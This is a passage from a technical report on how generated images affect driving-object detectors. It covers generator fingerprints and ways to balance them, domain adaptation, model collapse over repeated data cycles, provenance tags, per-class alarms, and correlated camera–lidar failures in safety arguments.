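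Only policies that pass these tests should run on hardware, at low speed, with force limits and a person ready to stop the machine. Trials should alternate between the old and new policies, using the same starting positions for both. Telling a 60% success rate from a 75% one takes about 150 trials of each policy, if the trials are independent.

Developers often use hardware trials to decide when to stop training, as Yin and colleagues recommend, but the final measurement needs fresh trials. If five saved versions all have a true success rate of 60% and each gets 20 trials, the highest of the five measured rates will average about 73%.

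## Reducing dependence on one generator

Once a developer has traced a fault to generated data through testing, they can often correct it without giving up the generator, though the remedy has to match the fault. For example, spreading the generator's fingerprint evenly across classes removes a shortcut, but it doesn't help a detector whose training data contained no handcycles.

### Making the fingerprint equally common

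In the wheelchair example, a generator made 900 of the 1,000 images with a wheelchair user and none of the other 99,000, so a missing fingerprint cut the odds of a wheelchair user tenfold. If s_w is the share of wheelchair images with the fingerprint and s_o the share of other images with it, the multiplier for an image without the fingerprint is

(1 − s_w) / (1 − s_o)

The developer can remove the penalty by giving the same fingerprint to 89,100 (90%) of the images without a wheelchair user. The multiplier is then 0.1 / 0.1, or 1. Among images without the fingerprint, 100 show a wheelchair user and 9,900 do not, which matches the odds of 1 to 99 in the whole collection. If the shapes in a camera frame justify a 50% probability of a wheelchair user, that probability now stays at 50% instead of dropping to 9%.

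Passing real images through the generator's autoencoder takes much less computation than generating 89,100 ordinary street scenes, because it skips the denoising steps. The existing labels also still fit. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) uses such reconstructed images, which carry the decoder's fingerprint, to train forensic classifiers.

If the developer keeps every ordinary image and adds one copy of each, only half of the ordinary images carry the fingerprint. The multiplier is then 0.1 / 0.5, and the probability in the even-odds case is still only 17%. Sampling the copies nine times as often as the originals restores the balance without deleting any real images.

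If the developer inserts objects into real frames, ordinary objects and empty patches of road also need the traces that insertion leaves. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) tested an early form of this by pasting kitchen products onto photographs. Detectors trained on plain pasted images reached a mean average precision (AP) of 65.9 on real kitchens. Blending the edges in several ways, and repeating each scene with every type of blending, raised this to 73.7. Also pasting in products outside the target list, so that a pasted edge no longer implied a target, raised it to 76.2. The added clutter may explain part of that last gain, and AP for one product, a sauce, fell from 66.2 to 55.6.

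Hiding the signs of pasting does not make an object's placement plausible. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018) found that pasting objects at random positions, even with blended edges, did not help detectors that must recognise a whole category rather than one specific product. For driving scenes, Zeng and colleagues say it is still an open problem to automatically keep inserted objects on the road and clear of other road users.

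Redrawing an object already in the scene avoids most placement errors, but people still have to check the results. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025), the generator sometimes drew no object or erased the original, and the researchers discarded those images by hand. Redrawing the background is riskier. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) reports that inpainting models tended to add unwanted objects, and that training on such images lowered detection performance even after filtering.

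### What the copies lose and leave out

Autoencoder copies of images lose fine detail. The autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 reduces each block of 8×8 pixels from 192 colour values to four numbers, a loss that *One-Step Diffusion Model for Image Motion-Deblurring* (2025) calls irreversible. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that training on such copies mainly harms a classifier's use of fine texture. *Compressing Sensor Data for Remote Assistance of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that a pretrained car detector performed inadequately on low-quality autoencoder reconstructions of driving images. Developers should therefore keep the original images in the training set and check whether the detector misses more small or distant objects.

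The copies must come from the exact version of the autoencoder that the generator uses. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) tested a score based on how little an image changes when it passes through an autoencoder. With the generator's own decoder, the score detected 94–100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, at a 5% false-alarm rate. With near-identical versions of those decoders, it detected only 7–42%.

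Even exact copies may lack some of the cues that a model can learn from generated images. In the same study, classifiers trained on generated images flagged only 15–25% of autoencoder copies. In the wheelchair example, suppose the detector relies on a cue that appears in every generated image but in only 20% of the copies. If 90% of ordinary images are copies, then 18% of ordinary images have the cue. The multiplier is 0.1 / 0.82, or 0.12, so the balancing has achieved almost nothing.

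In a more encouraging result from Pandey, a classifier trained only on photographs and their copies caught 87.5% of generated images at the same false-alarm rate, so the copies contain much of the trace. Pandey's classifiers are forensic, and an object detector may rely on different cues. To cover more of these cues, the developer can partly regenerate some copies, as in the noise version of the round-trip test, although this damages more detail.

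### Adapting generated images to real ones

Domain adaptation makes the training data, or the detector's internal representation of it, more like the data the detector will receive. A simple version swaps low-frequency amplitude. Each wave in an image's Fourier transform has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The program gives the generated image's longest waves the amplitudes of a real image and keeps the phases:

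x′ = F⁻¹[(M · A_real + (1 − M) · A_gen) · e^(jφ_gen)]

Here A_real and A_gen are the amplitudes, φ_gen is the generated image's phase, and *M* is 1 for the lowest frequencies and 0 elsewhere. F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image.

The swap changes brightness, colour and broad lighting, takes little compute and needs no training. But if *M* covers frequencies up to 0.01 cycles per pixel, the swap affects only patterns with a period of at least 100 pixels, so the peaks that a decoder leaves at 1/8 cycle per pixel remain. The swap is therefore better at correcting a mismatch in colour or lighting than at removing a fingerprint in fine texture.

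Separate normalization changes how the detector rescales its internal features. Many networks subtract each feature's average over the current batch of images and divide by its standard deviation. If a feature averages 2 on real images and 1 on generated ones, an evenly mixed batch averages 1.5, and the rescaled feature still separates the two sources. Calculating the statistics separately for each source centres both averages at zero. On the road, the detector uses the statistics from real images.

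Subtracting the generated average can remove useful signal when the generated and real images differ in content. If most generated images contain a wheelchair and few real ones do, the subtraction also removes part of the signal for wheels. Each batch should therefore have a similar mix of classes.

There is little direct evidence for separate normalization on current generators. Qraitem and colleagues found that freezing the normalization layers when training moved from generated to real images helped on some datasets. Li, Song and Zheng (2024) use a related design with two branches in *SAU*. One branch classifies all images regardless of source, and the other learns to tell real from generated images. They report better accuracy on datasets with many rare classes, but the mechanism differs from separate normalization.

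Feature alignment adds a penalty for differences between the two sources, for example

L = L_detect + λ · ‖mean f(real) − mean f(generated)‖²

where L_detect is the usual detection loss, *f* is the network's representation of an image and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The real images need no labels, which makes the method attractive when labelling is expensive.

Aligning the features of real and generated images cannot teach a detector to label an object the generator never drew, because the alignment penalty supplies no labelled examples of that object. Suppose handcycles make up 0.5% of road users in the unlabelled real images and never appear in the labelled generated ones. To match the two distributions exactly, the network has to represent handcycles like something the generator did draw, probably bicycles. Alignment could therefore make the detector more confident in the wrong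 label.

Exact alignment also causes errors when a class is more common in one source than the other. Suppose wheelchair users are 10% of the people in the generated images and 1% of those in the real ones. If alignment makes the feature distributions identical, a classifier using those features reports wheelchair users at the same rate *r* in both sets. Its error rates are then at least |r − 10%| and |r − 1%|, which add up to at least nine percentage points. Weighting the images so that each class has the same share in both sets removes this conflict, but it can't help when one set has no images of a class.

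### Turning simulator scenes into realistic video

A generator can also adapt images from a simulator. TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops self-driving software, uses NVIDIA's Cosmos models to make simulated camera images more realistic. *Synthetic camera data generation for autonomous driving detection models* (Tsutake, 2026) describes a process in which a simulator supplies video, object masks and edge maps, Cosmos Reason writes the prompts, and Cosmos Transfer redraws the video. TIER IV found the results usable for training, but the abstract of the November talk gives no miss rates.

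This approach can supply events that road recordings lack. One NVIDIA example starts with a simulated vehicle driving the wrong way, and the simulator provides exact depth and labels for every frame. For warehouses, NVIDIA's *Sim2Real Data Transfer* says the method narrows the gap with real images and improves detection.

However, redrawing replaces the renderer's fingerprint with the generator's. If every wrong-way vehicle in the training data comes from this pipeline, the generator's fingerprint predicts a wrong-way vehicle just as it predicted a wheelchair user. The developer should therefore send ordinary simulated traffic through the pipeline too. The developer should also check the labels after redrawing, since Azer and Flohr found that Cosmos Transfer could turn pedestrians around or move their limbs. To see whether redrawing helps, the developer can train one detector on the simulator's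 original images and another on the redrawn ones, then test both on real recordings.

### Combining several generators

Using several generators helps when they fail on different inputs. Suppose each of two generators omits 10% of vehicle types. If the omissions are independent, only 1% of types are missing from both. But if shared gaps in their training video account for eight of those ten percentage points, at least 8% are missing from both.

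Adding generators does not by itself remove the correlation between fingerprint and label. If four generators produce only images of wheelchair users, every image without a wheelchair user is still a photograph. The detector can then treat sensor noise, which decoders tend to remove, as evidence against a wheelchair user, and the multiplier stays at 0.1. All the generators also need to produce images without wheelchair users.

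*PolyGen* (Brusini, Sbrolli and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to match images with text, each using a total of 500,000 images from one to four generators. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet without labelled examples, accuracy after fitting a simple classifier to the model's features, and the average relative change across all tasks.

| Generators | Accuracy without examples (%) | Accuracy with a fitted classifier (%) | Average change |
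|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8.15 | 49.1 | – |
| + SDXL-Turbo | 8.53 | 47.5 | +3.1% |
| + SANA | 8.56 | 48.5 | +6.1% |
| + Stable Diffusion 2 | 8.92 | 48.9 | +6.2% |

The gains came mainly from tasks that involve language, and the fitted classifier did slightly worse. The study's headline gain of 19% also depends on training with four images per caption, which gave a 14.1% gain with only one generator.

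Brusini and colleagues also added a loss that pulls together the representations of images with the same caption. With four generators and four images per caption, accuracy without examples rose from 9.86% to 11.34%, but accuracy with a fitted classifier fell from 48.9% to 42.9%. They suggest that the loss removes texture cues. Accuracy with the fitted classifier also fell when all the images came from one generator (from 49.8% to 45.2%), so the loss probably removes useful detail along with the generators' traces. A detector that has to distinguish similar vehicles may need that detail.

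The last generator in the table, Stable Diffusion 2, barely changed the average. It has the same encoder as Stable Diffusion 1.5, so both lose the same detail before decoding. The small gain fits the expectation that related generators add little, though a single comparison is weak evidence. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) also supports this expectation, since it found that forensic classifiers trained on one autoencoder's copies could detect images from generators with that autoencoder but struggled with others. Adding a generator with the same autoencoder therefore gives the detector little new texture to learn from.

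*Scaling Text-Rich Image Understanding via Code-Guided Synthetic Multimodal Data Generation* (2025) reports a difference in the same direction as the main *PolyGen* result, using charts instead of photographs. Models trained on 45,000 charts from several drawing tools answered 75.2% of chart questions correctly, compared with 73.9% for models trained on the same number of charts from one tool. Neither study tested object detection on roads. Each extra generator brings its own file formats, labelling errors and version changes, so a developer should first check that the new generator draws something the current one does not.

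### Comparing generated images with real ones

Real-data anchoring means keeping a fixed set of real data in training or testing so that the generator's errors can be corrected. For training, the developer also has to decide whether a generated image adds anything that an existing real image would not.

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, compared images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 with real images from LAION-2B, the collection of two billion captioned images used to train it. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on either generated or real images of the target classes. On aircraft types, the model scored 64.9% before fine-tuning, 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images, and 82.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of real images. About 15,000 real images improved the score as much as 500,000 generated ones. Across all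 five benchmarks, real images matched or beat an equal number of generated ones.

To test the effect of the generator's traces, the researchers added noise to the real images and used Stable Diffusion to restore them. Any amount of this processing lowered accuracy on aircraft. Accuracy on ImageNet's broader classes did not drop much until the noise reached about half strength. The processed aircraft images were still better training data than fully generated ones, which often showed the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels. Adding generated images to the full set of real ones also made the aircraft classifier worse.

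The theoretical argument behind the comparison is the data-processing inequality. If *W* stands for the facts a detector needs to learn, *D* for the generator's training data and *S* for images that depend on *W* only through *D*, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where *I* measures shared information. A generator that uses no other information cannot tell the detector more about the world than its own training data could. Driving developers often do supply more, such as a layout from a recorded drive or a 3D model of a rare vehicle. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out the gains in Cosmos-Drive-Dreams or Dream4Drive.

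Later work has not closed the gap that Geng and colleagues found. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found a gap for newer generators, but they used real images from ImageNet instead of each generator's own training data. Repeating the original comparison requires the generator's training data, which many suppliers do not provide. A vehicle developer can run a similar test by searching its fleet recordings for the target object, then comparing a model trained on those examples with one trained on the same number of generated examples.

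### How much real data to keep, and when to use it

A fairly small body of real data can make synthetic images much more useful. *Cut, Paste and Learn* combined its pasted images with different shares of a real kitchen dataset and tested the detectors in other rooms:

| Share of real images used | Mean AP, real only | Mean AP, real and pasted |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5 |
| 10% | 15.8 | 43.2 |
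| 40% | 38.2 | 50.8 |
| 70% | 39.4 | 50.6 |
| 100% | 41.9 | 51.1 |

A detector trained on pasted images and 40% of the real data did almost as well as one trained on all the real data. This result is an average over six kitchen products, so it doesn't show how much real data a driving detector needs for rare road users.

The order of training also matters. In the dog and bird experiments by Qraitem and colleagues, accuracy on the worst combination was 72.6% when the model trained on generated images first and real images second. Reversing the order lowered it to 59.6%, about the same accuracy as mixing the two sources. Finishing on real images lets the model adjust to real texture, and because each stage uses only one source, an image's source cannot predict its label within that stage.

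The generated stage still needs balanced content. On a set of faces, worst-group accuracy was 82.3% after training on balanced generated images, but 69.6% when the generated images had the same skew as the real ones. The final stage can bring back that skew or make the detector forget objects that appear only in the generated data. If the real data contains no excavators, the developer should measure excavator recall before and after the final stage.

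*Diffusion Curriculum* (2024) starts with varied generated images and gradually moves to ones that closely follow real examples. It reports better accuracy on a dataset with between five and 1,280 real images per class. The method needs at least a few real images of each rare class.

### Collecting the missing cases

If no available generator draws an object correctly, the developer has to record real examples. Waiting for ordinary drives to capture them can take too long. If handcycles are 0.1% of road users and a vehicle passes 200 road users an hour, the vehicle will pass a handcycle about every five hours and need about 1,500 hours to record 300. Inviting 20 handcyclists to ride through 15 scenes each would also produce 300 recordings, but of only 20 riders and their handcycles. The developer should vary the light, clothing and surroundings, and reserve some riders for the test set.

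In the aircraft result, one real image was about as useful for training as 33 generated ones, so recording real images was the better choice if each cost less than about 33 times as much as a generated image. The ratio will differ for street scenes, but a developer can estimate it by training on several amounts of each kind of data.

### Choosing a remedy

Each retest below should include a second detector trained without the remedy, with the same number of training steps.

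| Symptom | Remedy | Retest on real images |
|---|---|---|
| After a round trip, the detector reports more wheelchair users than its real-data twin | Give an equal share of ordinary images the fingerprint, using the exact autoencoder version | Repeat the round trip with and without added noise, and measure misses on unaltered images |
| Confidence rises when only the object carries the trace | Redraw ordinary objects and empty patches of road | Repeat the region swaps |
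| The detector misses more small objects after balancing | Sample original images more often in every class | Compare miss rates by height in pixels |
| Generated frames have the wrong colour or lighting | Swap low-frequency amplitude or separate the normalization | Compare miss rates for each class, including those the generator omits |
| The generator draws only a few designs of an object | Add a generator with different training data and a different autoencoder | Compare recall at an equal number of generated images |
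| Scores rise on generated images but fall on real ones | Train on real data last | Compare common and rare objects before and after the final stage |
| No generator draws the object correctly | Record real examples | Test on people, objects and places absent from training |

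## Preventing bias from growing when generated data is reused

Most experiments so far, such as Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, generate data only once. Driving companies run a data engine, a repeated cycle of collecting, labelling or generating data, retraining the models and deploying them. If one round's detector helps choose the data for the next round's generator, a small gap in what the detector recognizes can grow with every cycle.

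### How a missed object leaves the record

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the usual cycle, in which the system flags difficult cases, annotators relabel them, and the developer retrains and redeploys the model. In Waymo's version, a "critic" model flags poor driving and sends those cases to a simulator. A generator adds further stages, and a handcyclist whom the detector misses can drop out at any of them:

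| Stage | What happens to the handcyclist |
|---|---|
| Upload | The detector reports nothing unusual, so the vehicle overwrites the recording |
| Labelling | If something else triggers an upload, the automatic labeller draws no box, or one marked "bicycle" |
| Selection | An engineer who searches the labels for handcycles finds none |
| Generator training | The rider is in the pixels but not in the layout, so the generator does not learn to draw a handcycle on request |
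| Generation | New layouts copy the old labels and contain no handcycles |
| Filtering | If the generator draws a handcycle by chance, a quality filter may reject it as a distorted bicycle |
| Detector training | Real frames with an unlabelled rider teach the next detector that handcyclists are background |
| Testing | Test labels from the same labeller do not count the rider as missed |

The loss at upload is permanent. People can repair the others as long as the raw recording exists.

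Taori and Hashimoto found in *Data Feedback Loops* that the growth of bias also depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Suppose a model labels 100 blurry riders, of whom 30 are handcyclists and the rest are cyclists. If it always picks the most likely class, it labels all 100 "cyclist", and the next training set has no blurry riders labelled "handcyclist". If it instead picked "handcyclist" at random 30% of the time, it would keep the share near 30%, though many individual labels would be wrong.

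### Working through the recursion

Suppose a class makes up 1% of the real data, and each generator produces it at only 70% of its share in the training data. If each round's output replaces all the earlier data, the class's share falls to about 0.17% after five rounds (1% × 0.7⁵).

Now suppose the developer keeps the original real data as a fixed fraction β of every training set. If p_n is the share after *n* rounds, p₀ the real share and *r* the fraction each generator reproduces, then

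p_(n+1) = β · p₀ + (1 − β) · r · p_n

and the share settles at

β · p₀ / (1 − (1 − β) · r)

With β = 0.5 and *r* = 0.7, this is 0.5% / 0.65, or about 0.77%. Another option is to keep everything and add a generated batch of the same size as the original data each round. The options compare as follows:

| Training data in each round | Share after 5 rounds | Share after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest generated data only | 0.17% | Almost zero |
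| 10% original real data, 90% latest generated | 0.34% | 0.27% |
| 50% original real data, 50% latest generated | 0.77% | 0.77% |
| Original real data and every generated batch | 0.63% | 0.34% |

When the developer keeps all the data, the share continues to fall, roughly in proportion to n^(−0.3), because real data makes up less and less of the pool.

These figures assume that every generator loses the same 30%, that there are enough examples for chance not to matter, that nobody requests extra examples of the class, and that the labels are correct. If an automatic labeller relabels the real half each round and recognises only 80% of the class, the share settles at 0.62% instead of 0.77%. The loss may also worsen as a class becomes rarer, since generators tend to draw rare objects less reliably.

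Chance can remove a class even when the generator has no bias. In a set of 300 independent clips, a 1% class has a 5% chance of not appearing. Under full replacement, a class that disappears can never return. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls the end point total collapse, in which the model produces only one outcome.

### Replacing data or accumulating it

Researchers call this progressive degradation model collapse, and they disagree about how easy it is to avoid. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied a series of linear regressions, each fitted to data from the one before. With *d* input variables, *T* samples per round and noise variance σ², the expected error after *n* rounds is

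replacing data: σ²d / (T − d − 1) · n

accumulating data: σ²d / (T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is ten times the first model's if each round's data replaces the last, but only 1.55 times if the data accumulates. The noise from round *i* affects 1/*i* of the accumulated data, so it adds only 1/*i*² to the squared error.

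Their experiments with language models and a generator of molecular structures showed the same contrast. With a face generator, accumulation greatly slowed the damage but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and other accessories. The average error can therefore stay low while rare details disappear. In road scenes, those details might include a white cane or a child trailer.

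*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarises the dispute that followed, in which some researchers argue that accumulation only delays collapse. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean error that grows without limit, but they list other uses, including the loss of all but a few kinds of output and the amplification of artifacts.

Whether the errors are random or systematic also matters. In the regression proof, each round adds random noise, which partly averages out over many rounds, whereas in the 70% example every generator errs in the same direction, so the errors don't average out. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) likewise finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse.

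Filtering can introduce such a bias. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied a loop that keeps only the generated samples closest to a preferred target. For normally distributed data, they prove that variety shrinks towards zero at a power-law rate, even when the developer keeps every earlier batch. The share in the last row of the table above shrinks similarly.

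They also tested filters on small photographs, using skewed sets of real images as references. After ten rounds, the images selected by a filter that kept those nearest the centre of its reference set covered 35% of the variety in the real data, compared with 48% for random selection. Combining references from several parties raised coverage to 58%. A developer of driving models who filters generated clips by their similarity to recordings from one city could discard valid scenes from elsewhere.

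### How much new real data is enough

In practice, developers keep recording new data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analysed this case for a normal distribution, with real and generated samples mixed in a growing pool and treated alike. The estimates converge to the truth if every batch contains a fixed share of new real data, however small, or even if that share shrinks towards zero slowly enough.

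However, convergence can be very slow. When less than half of each batch is generated, halving the squared error of the estimated mean takes about twice as much data. When 90% is generated, their equations imply it takes about 32 times as much.

Their generator also samples faithfully from its fitted distribution. If it lost 30% of a rare class each round, and half of each round's data were new and real, the class's share would settle at 0.77% instead of returning to 1%. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a less favourable result for diffusion models, which add errors of their own. In an experiment with only 10% new real data in each round, the generated distribution drifted steadily away from the real one.

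Generating more data reduces only random error. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that collapse is unavoidable when every round uses the same number of purely generated samples, but that increasing the number can limit the damage. Under its bound, doubling the sample each round keeps the error below twice that of the first model. If a generator draws too few handcycles, doubling the number of clips would not help, because the share of clips with handcycles would stay the same.

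### Bias across generations

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained chains of generators and classifiers in which each classifier learned from labels supplied by the previous one. With only generated data, the minority group in a set of celebrity faces fell to 0% of the output. On another set of faces, the images deteriorated but the balance of groups remained. Training on half real data greatly slowed the decline.

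The same experiments show that damage from a loop can go unnoticed when the loop also supplies the test labels. On coloured digits, accuracy on held-out original data fell by 10–15% over 40 rounds. But when the researchers scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was close to 100% and the measured gap between groups was close to zero. Using the current detector to label the next driving test set would be circular in the same way.

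In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a new generator on the current data, added its images and trained several classifiers on the mixture. They kept the original images in every round and used the previous round's classifier to help filter out generated images with uncertain predictions. A detector could play a similar role in a driving loop.

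They used three datasets. The first contained handwritten digits in three colours, spread either evenly or unevenly across the classes. CIFAR-20/100 contains small photographs of 100 subclasses, grouped into 20 classes. Hard ImageNet has 15 classes that tend to appear with particular backgrounds. For the first two datasets, one fairness measure was

equality of opportunity = 1 − average over pairs |TPR_i − TPR_j|

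where TPR_i is recall for subgroup *i*. The others were maximum disparity (the largest gap in recall), disparate impact (which compares ratios between subgroups) and accuracy on the weakest subgroups. For Hard ImageNet, the researchers hid the object and checked how far accuracy fell. A small drop means that the classifier was relying on the background.

| Dataset | Where bias shrank | Where bias grew or fluctuated |
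|---|---|---|
| Digits, even colours (10 rounds) | Most gaps narrowed slightly, and weak subgroups improved for two larger networks | Weak subgroups got worse for smaller networks, and one network fluctuated |
| Digits, uneven colours (10 rounds) | Gaps narrowed, and weak subgroups improved for AlexNet | Subgroup accuracy fell substantially for VGG-19 |
| CIFAR-20/100, trained from scratch (10 rounds) | Equality of opportunity and maximum disparity improved for every network | Disparate impact worsened for LeNet |
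| CIFAR-20/100, pretrained networks (10 rounds) | – | More networks lost accuracy and fairness, and subgroup accuracy fell sharply for ResNet-50 |
| Hard ImageNet (4 rounds) | All networks relied less on backgrounds | Overall accuracy fell for some networks and rose for smaller ones |

Bias therefore did not grow steadily. Chen and colleagues also found no steady growth when they replaced real images in a single round. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that each round multiplies bias by a factor that depends on the dataset, the network and the quality of the generator.

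The gap between groups can narrow while a model gets worse for all of them. If recall drops from 90% to 65% for one group and from 70% to 60% for another, the gap narrows from 20 points to five. On CIFAR-20/100, fairness improved for networks trained from scratch, but accuracy fell, by up to 20% for LeNet. The generated CIFAR images were poor, with a Fréchet distance above 200 in every round, so a modern driving generator could behave quite differently.

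### Evidence from driving

This loop is plausible because its parts exist, but no published study appears to have followed it in a working driving fleet, from a detector's misses through a retrained generator to the next detector. Nor has anyone published how quickly a rare class shrinks in a fleet's data.

The closest experiment is DriveDreamer-RSI, in which Yao and colleagues ran three rounds on nuScenes. Average precision (AP) rose in every round, but every round kept the real data, and the system updated the detector and scene-editing instructions without retraining the generator on its own output. In a separate comparison, regenerating the whole training set lowered AP for bicycles, one of the three classes with the fewest examples, while targeting the detector's weaknesses raised AP for all three.

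Driving policies can also get worse while the developer's main scores improve. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes training a policy on its failures over several rounds and scoring it on recorded driving. When the researchers then tested one model, AutoVLA, in scenes that responded to its actions, its pedestrian collision rate had risen from 35.6% to 74.9%. Further training in responsive scenes cut the rate to 12.3%. *DriveFoundry* (2026) trains on corrected failures together with a sample of earlier data, to help the model keep what it has learned.

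### Tagging every sample

Developers need to record where data came from when they create it, because recognising generated data later is unreliable, as Turgeman and Tirer point out. A tag for one clip might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the pixels | Generator version 4, autoencoder version 2 |
| Parent recording | Drive 8812, seconds 40–50 |
| Generations since a sensor | 2 |
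| Source of the labels | Detector version 11, no human check |
| Selection | Passed quality filter version 3 |

A sensor recording has a generation count of 0. A generated clip's count is one more than the highest count in its generator's training data. If the developer finds a fault in generator version 4, they can use the tags to find every clip that version made and every later generator trained on those clips.

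Labels need their own provenance record because a real frame can have bounding boxes from a detector trained on generated data. Software that crops or re-encodes a clip must copy the clip's provenance tag to the new file. If a world foundation model's training video is undisclosed, the count should be recorded as "unknown".

### Keeping real data and setting limits

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends capping the share of generated data, keeping a permanent core of human data in training, and freezing one model trained on human data. The frozen model can provide a second check on labels, though it will have its own blind spots.

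The developer also needs a set of real recordings with human labels, used only for testing. As roads change, the developer can add new recordings but should leave the original ones unchanged and keep reporting results on them separately.

Each subgroup needs its own limit on generated data, in addition to the overall cap. In a dataset that is 50% generated, 95% of the examples of wheelchair users might be generated. If a generator reproduces only 70% of a class's share, the developer can request about 1.43 times as many examples of that class. This restores the count but not the variety. Wyllie and colleagues also warn that repeatedly selecting minority examples can expose them to more labelling errors.

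Keeping some unlabelled sensor data protects against losses at upload. If a fleet drives 8,000 hours a day and its vehicles keep a random 0.1% of that time, regardless of what the detector reports, the fleet retains about 2,900 hours of recordings a year. If a vehicle passes a handcycle every five hours, as in the earlier example, these recordings contain about 580 such encounters. The developer can search them again whenever a better detector or a new list of suspected gaps becomes available. Where privacy rules require deletion, staged recordings can replace some of this data.

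### Setting an alarm for each slice

Overall scores may reveal growing bias too late. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that language models trained repeatedly on generated text became less fair well before the usual signs of collapse appeared, in some cases while their general scores improved. Developers of driving models should therefore track share of the data and recall separately for each slice.

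Suppose a class's expected share is 100 of 10,000 independent clips. Chance alone would usually keep the count between about 80 and 120, so a count of 70 should trigger an alarm. If the class should appear in only ten clips, a drop to seven could easily be due to chance, and the developer needs about 100,000 clips to detect the same 30% loss.

Like the tags used to compute lift, the count must come from the finished images, not the requests. When Yao and colleagues had their system plan all its edits at once, 117 of 1,248 attempted insertions changed nothing in the target area, but the system accepted them.

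The developer should measure each new detector's recall on the frozen reference set and compare it with a fixed baseline. If recall for wheelchair users falls by two points per round, comparing each detector only with the previous one will never trigger an alarm set at five points. A comparison with the original detector will trigger it in the third round, when the loss reaches six points. The developer can then stop the release, use the tags to find what changed, and retrain without the suspect data.

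## Accounting for shared failures in a safety argument

Retraining without suspect data corrects one developer's detector, but other developers may be using the same generator. A common-mode failure occurs when several systems fail on the same input from a shared cause. Suppose a generator never draws handcycles, and two companies each use it to make their own clips for training detectors of different designs. Unless their real recordings include handcycles, both detectors will probably miss them.

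Two sensors on one vehicle can fail together for the same reason. Cameras and lidar have different physical weaknesses, and developers often rely on one to catch what the other misses. But some world models, such as Waymo's, generate both kinds of data. If the camera and lidar detectors both learn from scenes from such a model, and those scenes contain no handcycles, both detectors may fail to recognize one.

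A safety argument is a structured, evidence-based case that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the argument includes a second sensor as a backup, it must also include an estimate of how often both sensors fail together.

### How widely developers share Cosmos

NVIDIA launched Cosmos 3 in June 2026 with a coalition of supporting companies. Digital Engineering 24/7's *NVIDIA Debuts Cosmos 3 Foundation Model for Physical AI* (2026) lists Agile Robots, Black Forest Labs, Generalist, LTX, Runway and Skild AI. Black Forest Labs and Runway also make their own generators, so a developer who adds one of these for variety should check what it shares with Cosmos.

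According to NVIDIA's *10M Downloads and Counting*, developers have downloaded Cosmos models 10 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This figure covers every Cosmos model, not only Cosmos 3, and does not count deployed vehicles or robots. One engineer can download a model many times and never use it in a product. But NVIDIA also offers Cosmos through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure, which need no download. Neither the download count nor the list of partners shows how many fleets use models trained on the same generated data.

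One supplier can also provide several parts of a developer's process. For its Halos safety system, NVIDIA describes one computer for training, another for simulation with Cosmos, and a third inside the vehicle. A developer who uses Cosmos for both training clips and simulated tests risks circular validation.

### The chance that both channels fail

Let A be 1 if the camera channel misses a person and 0 otherwise, and let B be the same for the lidar channel. Suppose each channel has the same miss rate *p*. The variance of A and of B is then p(1 − p), and their covariance is P(both miss) − p². The correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the variance:

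r = [P(both miss) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

P(both miss) = p² + r · p(1 − p)

If each channel misses one person in 1,000, the results are:

| Correlation of misses | Both channels miss | Compared with independent channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | – |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times as often |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 101 times as often |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 | 600 times as often |
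| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times as often |

If the camera's and lidar's misses have a correlation of 0.1, the lidar misses about 10% of the people the camera misses, although it misses only 0.1% of people overall.

A blind spot that affects very few people can produce a much higher correlation. Suppose handcyclists are 0.1% of road users, each channel misses 60% of them and 0.04% of everyone else, and the two channels fail independently within each group. Each channel's overall miss rate is still about one in 1,000. But 36% of handcyclists are missed by both channels, so the joint miss rate is about one in 2,800 and the correlation is 0.36. Handcyclists account for nearly all the people whom both channels miss.

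Assuming independence is tempting because it greatly reduces the testing needed. To support a joint miss rate below one in a million, a developer who assumes independence only needs to show that each channel misses fewer than one in 1,000 cases. That takes about 3,700 cases per channel with no misses. Testing the pair directly takes about three million cases, with none missed by both channels.

Measuring the correlation also takes many test cases. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) show in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test...* that the correlation *r* has to be about as small as *p* to get the full reduction in test cases. Showing that *r* is this small takes roughly (1.96/p)² cases, which is 3.8 million in this example.

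### Measured correlation between vision networks

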